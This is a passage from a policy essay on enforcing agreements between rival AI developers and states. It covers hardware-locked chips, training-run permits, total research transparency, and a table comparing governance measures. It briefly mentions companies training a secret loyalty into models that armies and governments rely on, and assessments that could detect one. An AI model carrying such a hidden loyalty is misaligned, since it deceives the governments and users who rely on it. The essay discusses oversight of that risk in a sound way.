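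Suppose Alder promises Birch a tenth of the computing capacity that runs Alder's best model. The chips could keep the model's weights encrypted, so that Birch could use the model without being able to copy it. They could also reject any command to cut Birch off that Birch hasn't signed. Unlike an ordinary contract, these controls would still protect Birch after Alder became much stronger.

If the chips are in Alder's country, Alder can switch off the power, but if they are in Birch's country, Birch can open them and try to extract the weights. A neutral country might host them, but it would have to be strong enough to resist pressure from both sides.

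Hardware could also give Birch a veto over large training runs. Each run would need a permit signed by both sides, and the chips would stop working together when the permit expired. Birch could then prevent Alder from secretly training a much stronger model. But Birch might refuse every permit until it had caught up, and Alder might use older chips that don't require a permit. The system would also have to distinguish one large training run from thousands of ordinary jobs.

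A veto would be most useful if both states feared losing control of AI more than they wanted to win. Otherwise the leader would have little reason to accept it. Amodei supports chip bills in Congress, including one on chip security, but he argues for them as ways to hold China back, not to give China a guarantee.

### Showing rivals all the research

The AI Futures Project proposes a more radical agreement in *Plan A*, its recommendation for how the United States should handle superintelligence. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI together through "total research transparency", so that neither had to fear the other was cutting corners. According to Planned Obsolescence, anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights and customers' data would remain protected.

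This would remove much of the guesswork in today's inspections, because outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance which facts would matter. They could also discuss what they found with anyone. Researchers at rival companies, who have the knowledge and the motive to find violations, could point out when a company was following a rule's wording but not its purpose. A company would also find it much harder to train a secret loyalty into a model that armies and governments rely on.

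Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that the sacrifice would be enormous, since companies would lose most of their valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. According to the post, the world will more likely have to settle for a limited system of outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop.

Sharing research is also dangerous if only some participants are honest, because a state with a hidden data center could read everyone else's work and keep its own secret. Bostrom's objection to openness, that sharing methods makes the race closer, applies here too. *Plan A* answers this by having the two states regulate development jointly, so that a close rival can't race ahead. Transparency without enforceable limits could make matters worse, and enforcing limits would require states to find hidden computing power as well as read each other's code.

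### Which means address which routes?

Existing measures are best at discouraging careless testing. Only the hardware and transparency designs would do much to protect a rival the leader wanted to cut off. In the table, "partly" means a measure would make the behavior easier to see or less worthwhile without reliably preventing it.

| Means | Status in December 2026 | Keeping the best model in-house | Withholding research skills | Cutting off a rival | Releasing too early | Dropping a pledge | Using the lead to take power |
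|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Agreed, first phase | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly, if they find a hidden loyalty |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | SB 53 in force, RAISE from 2027 | Partly, through confidential summaries | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
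| Power to block models | Proposal | Partly, if the model is dangerous | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly, but officials could abuse it |
| US-China dialogue | Agreed in September | No | No | No | Partly, through shared testing practices | No | No |
| Hardware guarantees | Design | Partly, through guaranteed access | Partly, if access covers the full model | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Partly, through a veto on training | Yes, for promises the chips can enforce | Partly |
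| Total research transparency | Design | Partly, because rivals could copy the methods | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
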